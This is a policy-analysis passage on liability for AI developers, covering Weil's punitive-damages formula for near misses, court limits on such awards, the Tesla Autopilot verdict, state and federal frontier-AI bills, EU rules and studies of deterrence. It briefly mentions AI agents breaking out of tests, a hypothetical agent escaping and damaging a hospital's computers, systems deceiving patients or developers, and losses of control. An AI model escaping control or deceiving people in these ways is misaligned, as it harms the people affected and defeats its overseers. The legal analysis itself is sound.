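S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one victim. N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, here $950 million. CP is the victim's loss, and CT is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected beforehand. If the near miss caused $10 million of harm and had a 10% chance of happening, CT is $1 million. A single victim who suffered the whole loss would receive ten times N, or $9.5 billion, in punitive damages.

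Weil also says that estimating CT amounts to measuring the harm the system has actually done, because its owner will withdraw it once the danger is known. Using that figure would be a mistake, because CT would then be $10 million and the award $950 million. With a 10% chance of having to pay it, the company would expect to lose only $95 million, a tenth of what the plan requires.

The last part of the formula reflects how much precautions against each injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average for all the payable harms. A patient whom the system deceived might therefore receive five times as much per dollar of injury as one hurt by an ordinary software fault.

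The formula also removes the incentive to hide a problem instead of solving it. A company might train its system to avoid small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. If this halved the chance of a near miss to 5%, CT would fall to $500,000 and the award would double to $19 billion, so the company would still expect to pay $950 million. It could lower this amount only by reducing the catastrophic risk or eliminating near misses.

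American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the loss of eight billion lives in a human extinction would be valued at $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million risk of it at $80 billion. A $50 billion company could not pay that even if a near miss were certain. American wrongful death law, by contrast, generally compensates survivors and not the dead person's loss of life, so damages for a sudden, painless extinction would be zero. Weil wants legislatures to correct this.

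### What American law allows

Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a company that owed ordinary damages under strict liability would not normally owe punitive ones. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil admits that courts are unlikely to drop this requirement, since they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell's advice on damages either. Many lawyers think punitive damages express society's disapproval, and it makes little sense to express disapproval of a company that took every reasonable precaution.

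State legislatures could abolish the requirement. Until they do, the plan could work only against companies that knew of a serious danger and went ahead. A developer whose agents had already broken out of several tests might be such a company.

The Constitution also limits the size of an award. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that refused to settle claims against a customer for $50,000 and assured him that his assets were safe. After he lost at trial, it suggested he sell his house. Utah's Supreme Court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in ordinary damages. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the award down and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

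With $10 million of actual damage, Weil's plan requires a 950 to 1 ratio of punitive to actual damages. At 9 to 1, the punitive award would be $90 million. That would add $9 million to the company's expected payments, closing less than 1% of the gap.

The Court also gave no weight to an argument much like Weil's. Utah's judges had relied on testimony that State Farm would face punishment in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, that rate would have justified damages of $50 billion. The Supreme Court thought the Utah court's reasons were irrelevant to whether the award was reasonable or proportionate.

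Judges may sometimes consider harm that did not happen. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court limited this to harm the plaintiff might have suffered. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million after her lawyer asked jurors to consider how many other smokers had died in Oregon. The Court held 5–4 that jurors may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and may treat danger to the public only as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was. A deceived patient could therefore seek punitive damages on the grounds that the AI system might have killed her, but not for the danger to a million other people.

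Weil hopes that a statute warning companies in advance would satisfy the Court. Such a statute would address the concern about fair notice, but jurors would still be punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and for harm that never occurred. A civil penalty, paid to the state, for creating the risk would probably be constitutionally safer. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but judges compare a fine with the gravity of the offence, not with one victim's loss.

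### Benavides v. Tesla

A recent award against Tesla is far smaller than $9.5 billion and is already in dispute. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

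In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for them to share (Insurance Journal, 2026). The $42.6 million in compensation was Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million, and McGee had settled separately. The jury punished Tesla even though it held the driver more responsible, unlike the prosecutors in the Uber case.

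The punitive award was 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, a single-digit ratio. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation, supporting Tesla, argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also took Tesla's side, although he is himself suing OpenAI and Sam Altman. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but $387 million if based on the whole loss, in which case the punitive award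 could stand. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, so the AI company would owe at most $30 million in punitive damages there for its near miss. Weil would need states to change their caps and the Supreme Court to change its position.

### Can a jury measure the risk?

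Weil would have experts divide the danger into scenarios. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing the catastrophe, and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 5% and 2%, the scenario's probability would be 1 in 1,000. The total for all scenarios is a minimum, because the experts will have missed some. They would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer could have judged it before the release. They could use the near miss to decide which scenarios to examine, but should not raise their estimates because of it.

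Expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of 100. Weil replies that juries can make large errors as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. That is true only if the company can pay the largest awards. Suppose nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $95 billion. The average is $9.5 billion, but a company with $50 billion expects to pay only $5 billion.

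A fixed formula would make awards more consistent. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one in which damages rise steeply with the number of items a case meets on a checklist of ways AI could become dangerous. Weil finds this arbitrary, partly because many of the items are matters of degree. A crude formula might still deter better than an accurate one that juries could not apply.

Weil also argues that regulators need to know more than juries, because they must understand both how large a risk is and how to reduce it. Under his plan, the developer must find the right precaution. This is one reason Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. However, some precautions are obvious, and a regulator can order a company to check a test environment for internet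 connections without estimating any probability.

### If near misses are rare or hidden

The plan works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the most a company could pay if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that amount if there are ten. For the company with $50 billion, a near miss must be at least 19 times as likely as the $1 trillion disaster. Otherwise, the award needed to close the gap would exceed everything the company owns.

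Nobody knows whether AI systems will produce near misses before they cause a catastrophe. The most dangerous ones might show no sign of trouble until they were able to cause one. Weil admits this, and says that if near misses prove unlikely, governments may have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

He points out that the plan can deter companies even if no near miss occurs, as long as they expect one. But they may also expect to conceal it. A possible $9.5 billion award would create Arlen's problem on a much larger scale, by giving a developer a strong reason to monitor its systems less closely or to avoid telling victims that its system was the one that harmed them.

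Victims who did find out would have far more reason to sue. Hugging Face might have been less forgiving towards OpenAI if it could have collected billions. The chance of such a large award would also attract weak claims, and Weil suggests that some of the money need not go to the plaintiff.

### The burden on useful work

Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on a socially useful technology, and his objection applies to Weil's plan. Dynamite is also useful yet subject to strict liability, so usefulness alone should not rule it out for AI. But Weil agrees that judges are unlikely to impose it unless someone persuades them that AI is exceptionally dangerous. Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

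Weil argues that strict liability would slow innovation only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. He leaves out benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Suppose a release would earn its developer $600 million, give other people $2 billion in benefits and cause $1 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $1.6 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $400 million and cancel the release. Under negligence law, it could go ahead if it took reasonable care. Weil acknowledges that developers might also move to countries with weaker rules.

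Going through legislatures instead of courts would be difficult. Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never pass laws to make suing easier, though his plan might look moderate beside a ban on advanced AI. He was still promoting the plan in February 2026, in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

### Liability in a race

A company in a race may care little about a judgment that is years away. If it discounts future costs by 15% a year and expects to pay in eight years, a $9.5 billion award is equivalent to paying $3.1 billion today. Winning the race might bring in far more than that before the case reached a jury.

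Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human mental work. The leader pays a cost of I and wins a prize worth V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, each rival loses D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Because both bear the same expected loss from a catastrophe, each prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

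Suppose the system has a 90% chance of being safe, deployment costs $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $10 trillion. Each rival would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds $111 billion, but the leader expects a net gain only if the prize exceeds $1.22 trillion. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where rivals race even though the winner expects to lose money.

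A penalty that only the leader pays would change this. Tan calculates that it must reach 2D, the combined loss of both rivals, before the leader makes the choice that is best for both. In the example that is $20 trillion, which he concedes nobody could put up. He argues correctly that a smaller liability would still help, but a liability of $50 billion would raise the point at which rivals start to race only from $111 billion to $117 billion.

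Tan's penalty is a deposit rather than damages. The developer would pay it in advance and lose it by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate, so nobody would have to wait for a trial. In his equations, the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe, but he describes it as lost either way. If the loss were certain, the deposit needed in the example would fall from $20 trillion to $2 trillion. That is still far more than most companies could pay, but with certain loss, a $50 billion deposit would raise the racing point to $167 billion.

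The model also assumes that the follower gets nothing and that a rival will deploy if one side waits. Companies that sell competing chatbots are in a different position, since the second-best can still earn billions. Tan recommends sharing the prize to make the contest less extreme. In the example, promising the follower about 48% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy too early, even with no liability.

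Tan predicts that a near miss would not slow the race by itself, because it would only make both sides think a catastrophe would be worse. A developer that believed its own system was safer than its rival's might even speed up. Weil's punitive damages would fall only on the company that caused the near miss, so by Tan's logic they should have some effect. They would have much less effect if the rivals were governments, which can refuse to let anyone sue them.

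## Liability rules for AI developers in American and European law

Weil's plan needs new statutes, but the American states that have legislated on frontier AI have passed much milder laws. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and their attorneys general can fine companies that don't. None of these laws gives injured people a new right to damages. Congress has considered tougher rules but hasn't passed any, while the European Union has adopted larger fines and made it easier to sue.

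### Three state laws and a veto

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

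In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it imposes no general duty of care. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act the same year with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

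Illinois adopted the same two figures in SB 315, which became law in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, a requirement neither of the other states has.

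The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. California's Act has no such clause, but it leaves the fines to the attorney general. In all three states the company pays any fines, not its executives. Illinois requires privately held developers to disclose everyone who has owned at least 5% of the company in the past five years. That could help the state find the money if owners took it out of the company, as the Sacklers did at Purdue.

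### Immunity or strict liability for the same disaster

Illinois legislators also considered SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have been protected if it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also have qualified by agreeing to follow EU safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

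*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project said that 90% of Illinois residents in its poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability, a figure repeated in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). As he described it, though, the poll question did not mention the conditions a company would have to meet. The state Senate returned the bill to its Assignments committee in May, as usually happens when a bill misses a deadline.

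The model bill set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its model caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue alone or as a class. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, each would owe the victims the full amount and could then recover the others' shares from them. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

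The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also forbid developers to pass their liability to customers by contract. The institute describes liability as falling only on the companies that train or control frontier models. The bill has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it, and even then it would not solve the judgment-proof problem.

### Should meeting a standard protect a developer?

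There is a good argument for some liability shields. Negligence law pushes a company to buy an adequate safeguard only if the company can tell what a court will consider adequate, and an official standard can make that clear. In the earlier example, a company that expects to lose half its cases faces $60 million in expected payments if it skips a $50 million safeguard. Immunity for companies that install the safeguard would make it worth buying. The company could release its product without worrying that a jury would demand more, and an insurer could judge the risk more easily.

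SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability at a much lower cost. Munis reports that the bill had no measure to enforce the safety plan it required. If writing and publishing the documents cost $1 million, a company could spend that amount to escape $60 million of expected liability and avoid spending $50 million on the safeguard, unless skipping the safeguard was reckless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that it would be very hard to prove a developer had acted intentionally. Recklessness is easier to prove, especially if the company's staff had warned it, but the bill would still have shielded developers from liability for ordinary carelessness in the worst disasters.

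A stricter condition would be certification from outside the company. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given a developer a defence in injury claims if a private body approved by the state had certified its system. This is better than rewarding a company for publishing its own plan, but developers could choose a lenient certifier if the state approved several and did not watch them closely.

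Even a demanding safety standard can become outdated. One written for chatbots would barely cover 1,200 AI agents exchanging messages during a hacking test, and if compliance already made a company immune from liability, the company would gain nothing by adding precautions against that danger. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but let a jury decide that a careful company would have done more. This gives companies less certainty than immunity would, but it preserves their reason to respond to new dangers. A legislature that wants to give companies stronger protection could make it expire when the standard does, and deny it to a company that knew of a danger the standard had missed.

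The RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would give developers a narrower immunity that applies when a professional, such as a doctor, makes a mistake while using an AI product, except in cases such as fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Under the model by De Chiara and colleagues, this immunity is justified only if the threat of liability makes the doctor check the output. If checking is impractical, the immunity removes the developer's incentive to prevent harm without replacing it with an effective one.

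### What Congress has proposed

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would most directly affect cases like the Raines'. It would let people bring federal claims over an AI system's defective design or a failure to warn, so OpenAI could no longer defeat such a claim by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

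The bill would also cancel contract terms that waive a user's rights or dictate where a claim must be heard. That could restore the class actions that companies now block with arbitration clauses. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, a business that used its system could have to pay instead. The bill would apply to harm from before its passage, which would help existing victims but cannot deter past conduct.

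The bill is less clear about whether individuals would have to pay. It defines a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a product. Read literally, this could include an employed engineer. A court would probably hold the business that supplies the product liable instead. Congress should make this explicit, because a junior programmer who feared liability for the whole product might quit.

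Representative Lori Trahan announced a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups it with the Hawley–Murphy bill as a response to hacking by AI agents. A new right to sue would particularly help organisations that suffer purely financial losses.

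A Senate draft would go further by creating a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block unsafe releases. The senators had not published a text as of mid-September. Its wording will matter because a company can aim to prevent disasters and still omit an obvious precaution. Congress would also have to decide whether victims, or only the government, could sue over a breach.

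### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July. It would require published safety frameworks, annual audits and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risk adequately.

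The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a much weaker test than the Hand formula. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and $5 billion in expected harm would pass, even if the developer had refused to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would halve the harm. Under the Hand formula, the developer would be negligent because the safeguard would cost less than the $2.5 billion of harm it would prevent.

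If the Secretary of Commerce ordered a company to suspend or restrict a dangerous model, defying the order could cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully violated it, or directed others to, could also receive up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. An executive would find it hard to plead ignorance of an order addressed to the company. But as with the British offences for managers under the Online Safety Act, individuals risk punishment only after an official has recognised the danger.

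Two other proposals would punish defiance or sabotage of safety controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose penalties of up to $20 million a day on a company that ignored an emergency shutdown order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover an attack like the one that prompted it. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would make it a crime for AI company employees to disable technical safeguards or deploy unauthorised systems. It would need an exception for safety research, because researchers often have to disable a safeguard to find out what a model can do without it.

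None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won control of both chambers in November's elections, but members of Congress still disagreed about the core of an AI law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

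### Would federal law override the states?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Rep. Scott Peters, who supports the bill, defended uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

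The differences between state AI laws are fairly small so far. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies all three. The argument that state laws form a patchwork would be stronger if states began to require incompatible tests or safeguards.

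The override would not block most lawsuits, because it preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers. Ordinary negligence and consumer protection claims should therefore survive, including the pending state suits against OpenAI. A 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years was much broader. Its opponents warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that it would block even claims by people whom AI systems had injured or defrauded. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

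Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, advised Congress to state expressly that federal AI law does not displace state tort claims, because defendants will otherwise argue that it does. The FRONTIER Act's exception probably preserves these claims, but naming them would avoid years of litigation. The clause would also leave unclear whether a state law making AI developers strictly liable would survive, since that law would target developers without regulating their audits or disclosures.

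Trahan proposed a revision on 19 November that would override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

This dispute is also about who enforces the law. Under the original bill, state attorneys general could collect the federal penalties, but their case would have to wait if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation. A lenient administration could therefore take over a case and settle it cheaply. If states kept their own laws, they could pursue a company that the federal government wanted to protect.

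### Europe's fines and its new product liability rules

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently breaks duties such as documenting a model or, for the most capable models, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The company pays the fine, and its managers are not personally liable under this provision.

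In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive on compensation for harm caused by AI. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier to prove that the fault had influenced what the AI system did. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer discrimination or purely financial losses therefore still depend mostly on national law.

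People who are physically injured gain more from the revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, so the defence that a chatbot is a service or a collection of ideas should be much weaker in Europe. Liability is strict, but the product has to be defective. A maker that still controls the software through updates can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale.

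If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely, and the company then has to prove otherwise.

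These rules could help a family with the evidence problem described earlier, in which a dangerous chatbot feature caused 43% of the suicides in a group. It is unclear whether European judges would call a 43% chance "likely". But the disclosed records might show how the feature affected the family's child, which could raise the probability that it caused the death well above 43%.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict this defence. AI developers are likely to rely on it when a model does something that surprises even experts. The directive does not cap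 total damages, but without punitive damages the company still compensates only the victims who sue and win.

### Fines in proportion

Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year. A company with exactly $40 billion would earn the maximum fines back in the following times:

| Rule | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
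| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| Proposed FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 6.6 hours |
| Vetoed SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion of computing | $100 million | 22 hours |
| Proposed FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million | 2.7 days |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

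A $1 million fine cannot make a $50 million safeguard worth buying, even if the company is certain to be caught, unless a court counts many violations. With a $1.2 billion fine, the safeguard would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the fine by slightly more than four percentage points.

A fine set as a percentage of turnover also rises with a company's size, unlike a fixed sum. But the European fine is based on the previous year's turnover. If a company's revenue doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, less than six days of current revenue.

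### Why audits may matter more than fines

A developer can pay a $1 million fine once, but a record of what it knew may be used against it for years. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), auditors will see unredacted documents. They must describe any important departures from the Act's requirements, recommend improvements, and assess whether the company has named senior people to carry out its safety framework and given them enough authority. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

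Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer is not checking its test environments for outside connections, although its own framework requires it to. The developer does nothing, and in September an agent escapes and damages a hospital's computers. The hospital cannot sue under the Illinois Act, but it can sue for negligence. The published report would help the hospital get past a motion to dismiss, after which it could ask the court for the full version. Proof that managers had read the warning could show recklessness rather than mere carelessness, and so lead to punitive damages. If the report named the manager responsible for test environments, it might also support a claim against that manager personally.

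Illinois exempts incident reports and unredacted audits from public-records requests. The exemption prevents a journalist from obtaining the state's copy, but does not by itself stop a judge from ordering the developer to produce its own. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to keep their outside assessments for only five years. The Future of Life Institute proposes giving victims six years to sue from the day they discover an injury, so a developer could discard the assessments before that period ends.

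A published framework can also be used as evidence against the company. If a company claims to monitor every dangerous test but doesn't, a state can accuse it of misleading the public, much as California has accused OpenAI. The Illinois Act separately prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies may respond by making vaguer promises, so a regulator needs to set minimum contents for these frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would require.

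Which incidents developers must report depends on how the law defines them. In Illinois, a developer generally has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. Most of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control probably would not have met this definition. The FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control of a frontier model, which would give investigators evidence of repeated failures before anyone was hurt.

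Compulsory audits partly solve the problem Arlen identified, because a company cannot avoid creating evidence by choosing not to investigate. But its staff can still be careful about what they write down, and the developer still chooses its auditor. Illinois forbids developers and auditors to have a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer could replace a strict auditor the following year. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct.

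The FRONTIER Act would make its licensed assessors immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. Assessors would therefore have much less reason than Kraakman's gatekeepers to refuse a bad client, although the government could still revoke a careless assessor's licence. But few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could make them liable for a $1 trillion disaster. A more limited immunity that left negligent assessors liable for a few years' fees would preserve some financial incentive without driving them out of the market.

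## What studies have measured about liability and company conduct

The AI laws and bills are based on the assumption that companies take more care when carelessness could cost them more. Researchers have tested this assumption on factories, nursing homes, banks and hospitals. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no comparable study of AI companies. The changes that followed the chatbot lawsuits can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, because new laws and official inquiries arrived at about the same time.

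### Factories whose parents escaped clean-up costs

Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the government can make the owner or operator of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of about $43 million. If the polluter was an insolvent subsidiary, the government could pursue its parent company, but federal courts disagreed about when. In seven of eleven federal circuits, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In the other four, a parent was liable only if a court pierced the corporate veil. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Since then, a parent has been liable as an operator only if it helped run the polluting site itself.

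The ruling reduced parent companies' exposure to liability in seven regions and changed it much less in the other four. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure what happens when liability falls. They examined reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003 by factories belonging to subsidiaries of 6,953 parent companies. They compared factories in the seven regions with factories in the other four that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

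In the five years after the ruling, factories in the seven regions put about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground, relative to factories in the other regions. Their emissions into air and water, which Superfund enforcement mostly does not cover, did not change measurably. Ground waste also did not change measurably at factories without a parent company, so a regional economic boom is unlikely to explain the increase.

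The factories did not produce more goods or employ more people, but they made about 15% to 17% fewer of the changes to equipment and processes that reduce waste. The effect was concentrated among subsidiaries that paid their bills late, which were the most likely to leave a parent with clean-up costs, and in companies whose executives gained most from swings in the share price. Executives with stock options gain from such swings because an option's value rises with the share price but cannot fall below zero. Akey and Appel urge caution about these comparisons between groups because the factories also differed in other ways.

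The main weakness is the statistical treatment of zeros. Nearly 85% of the records showed no ground waste. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms, a common practice in finance. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) show in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* that this practice can get the size of an effect wrong, and even its direction. They re-estimated one result from each of six published papers, including Akey and Appel's, with a method that handles zeros better. The estimates changed markedly in all six and reversed direction in three.

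The 5% to 9% estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much more the factories polluted. The decline in waste-reducing changes is more reliable evidence because the researchers recorded only whether a factory had made such a change, so they didn't need to use a logarithm. A similar yes-or-no measure shows that factories with publicly traded parent companies became about three percentage points more likely to put a given chemical into the ground.

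An AI developer could use a subsidiary in the same way. The $50 million safeguard in the earlier example lowers the chance of harm by two percentage points. If the developer moved its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with $500 million in assets, that safeguard would reduce expected payments by only $10 million, compared with $80 million if the parent had to pay any damages the subsidiary couldn't.

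### Bankers who married after the law changed

*Bestfoods* changed companies' liability but not that of their managers. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) tests personal liability more closely, using New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New state laws had begun to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after the change had less of his household's wealth at risk than one who had married before it.

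Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was greatest where the wife was relatively wealthy, as one would expect if the protected property was the cause.

This is good evidence that personal liability can make managers careful, but these bankers had no directors' insurance. A modern executive whose company and insurers will pay is more like the bankers who married later.

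### Punishment on its own and in combination

*The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* concludes that companies respond less to legal threats than theory suggests. The theory, as the paper describes it, is that companies should be easy to deter because they exist to make profits and their executives have income and status to lose.

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. They found 265 eligible studies of laws, penalties and regulation, and averaged comparable results. The table gives some of these averages as correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive number means less offending. All come from studies that measured the legal threat and the offending at the same time.

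| Measure | Whose offending | Results averaged | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
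| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punishment alone had no reliable effect on either group. Combined measures did better, but their correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in offending. The results for regulation depended on the method. Eight other results, based on comparing groups of companies instead of calculating correlations, showed a substantial benefit.

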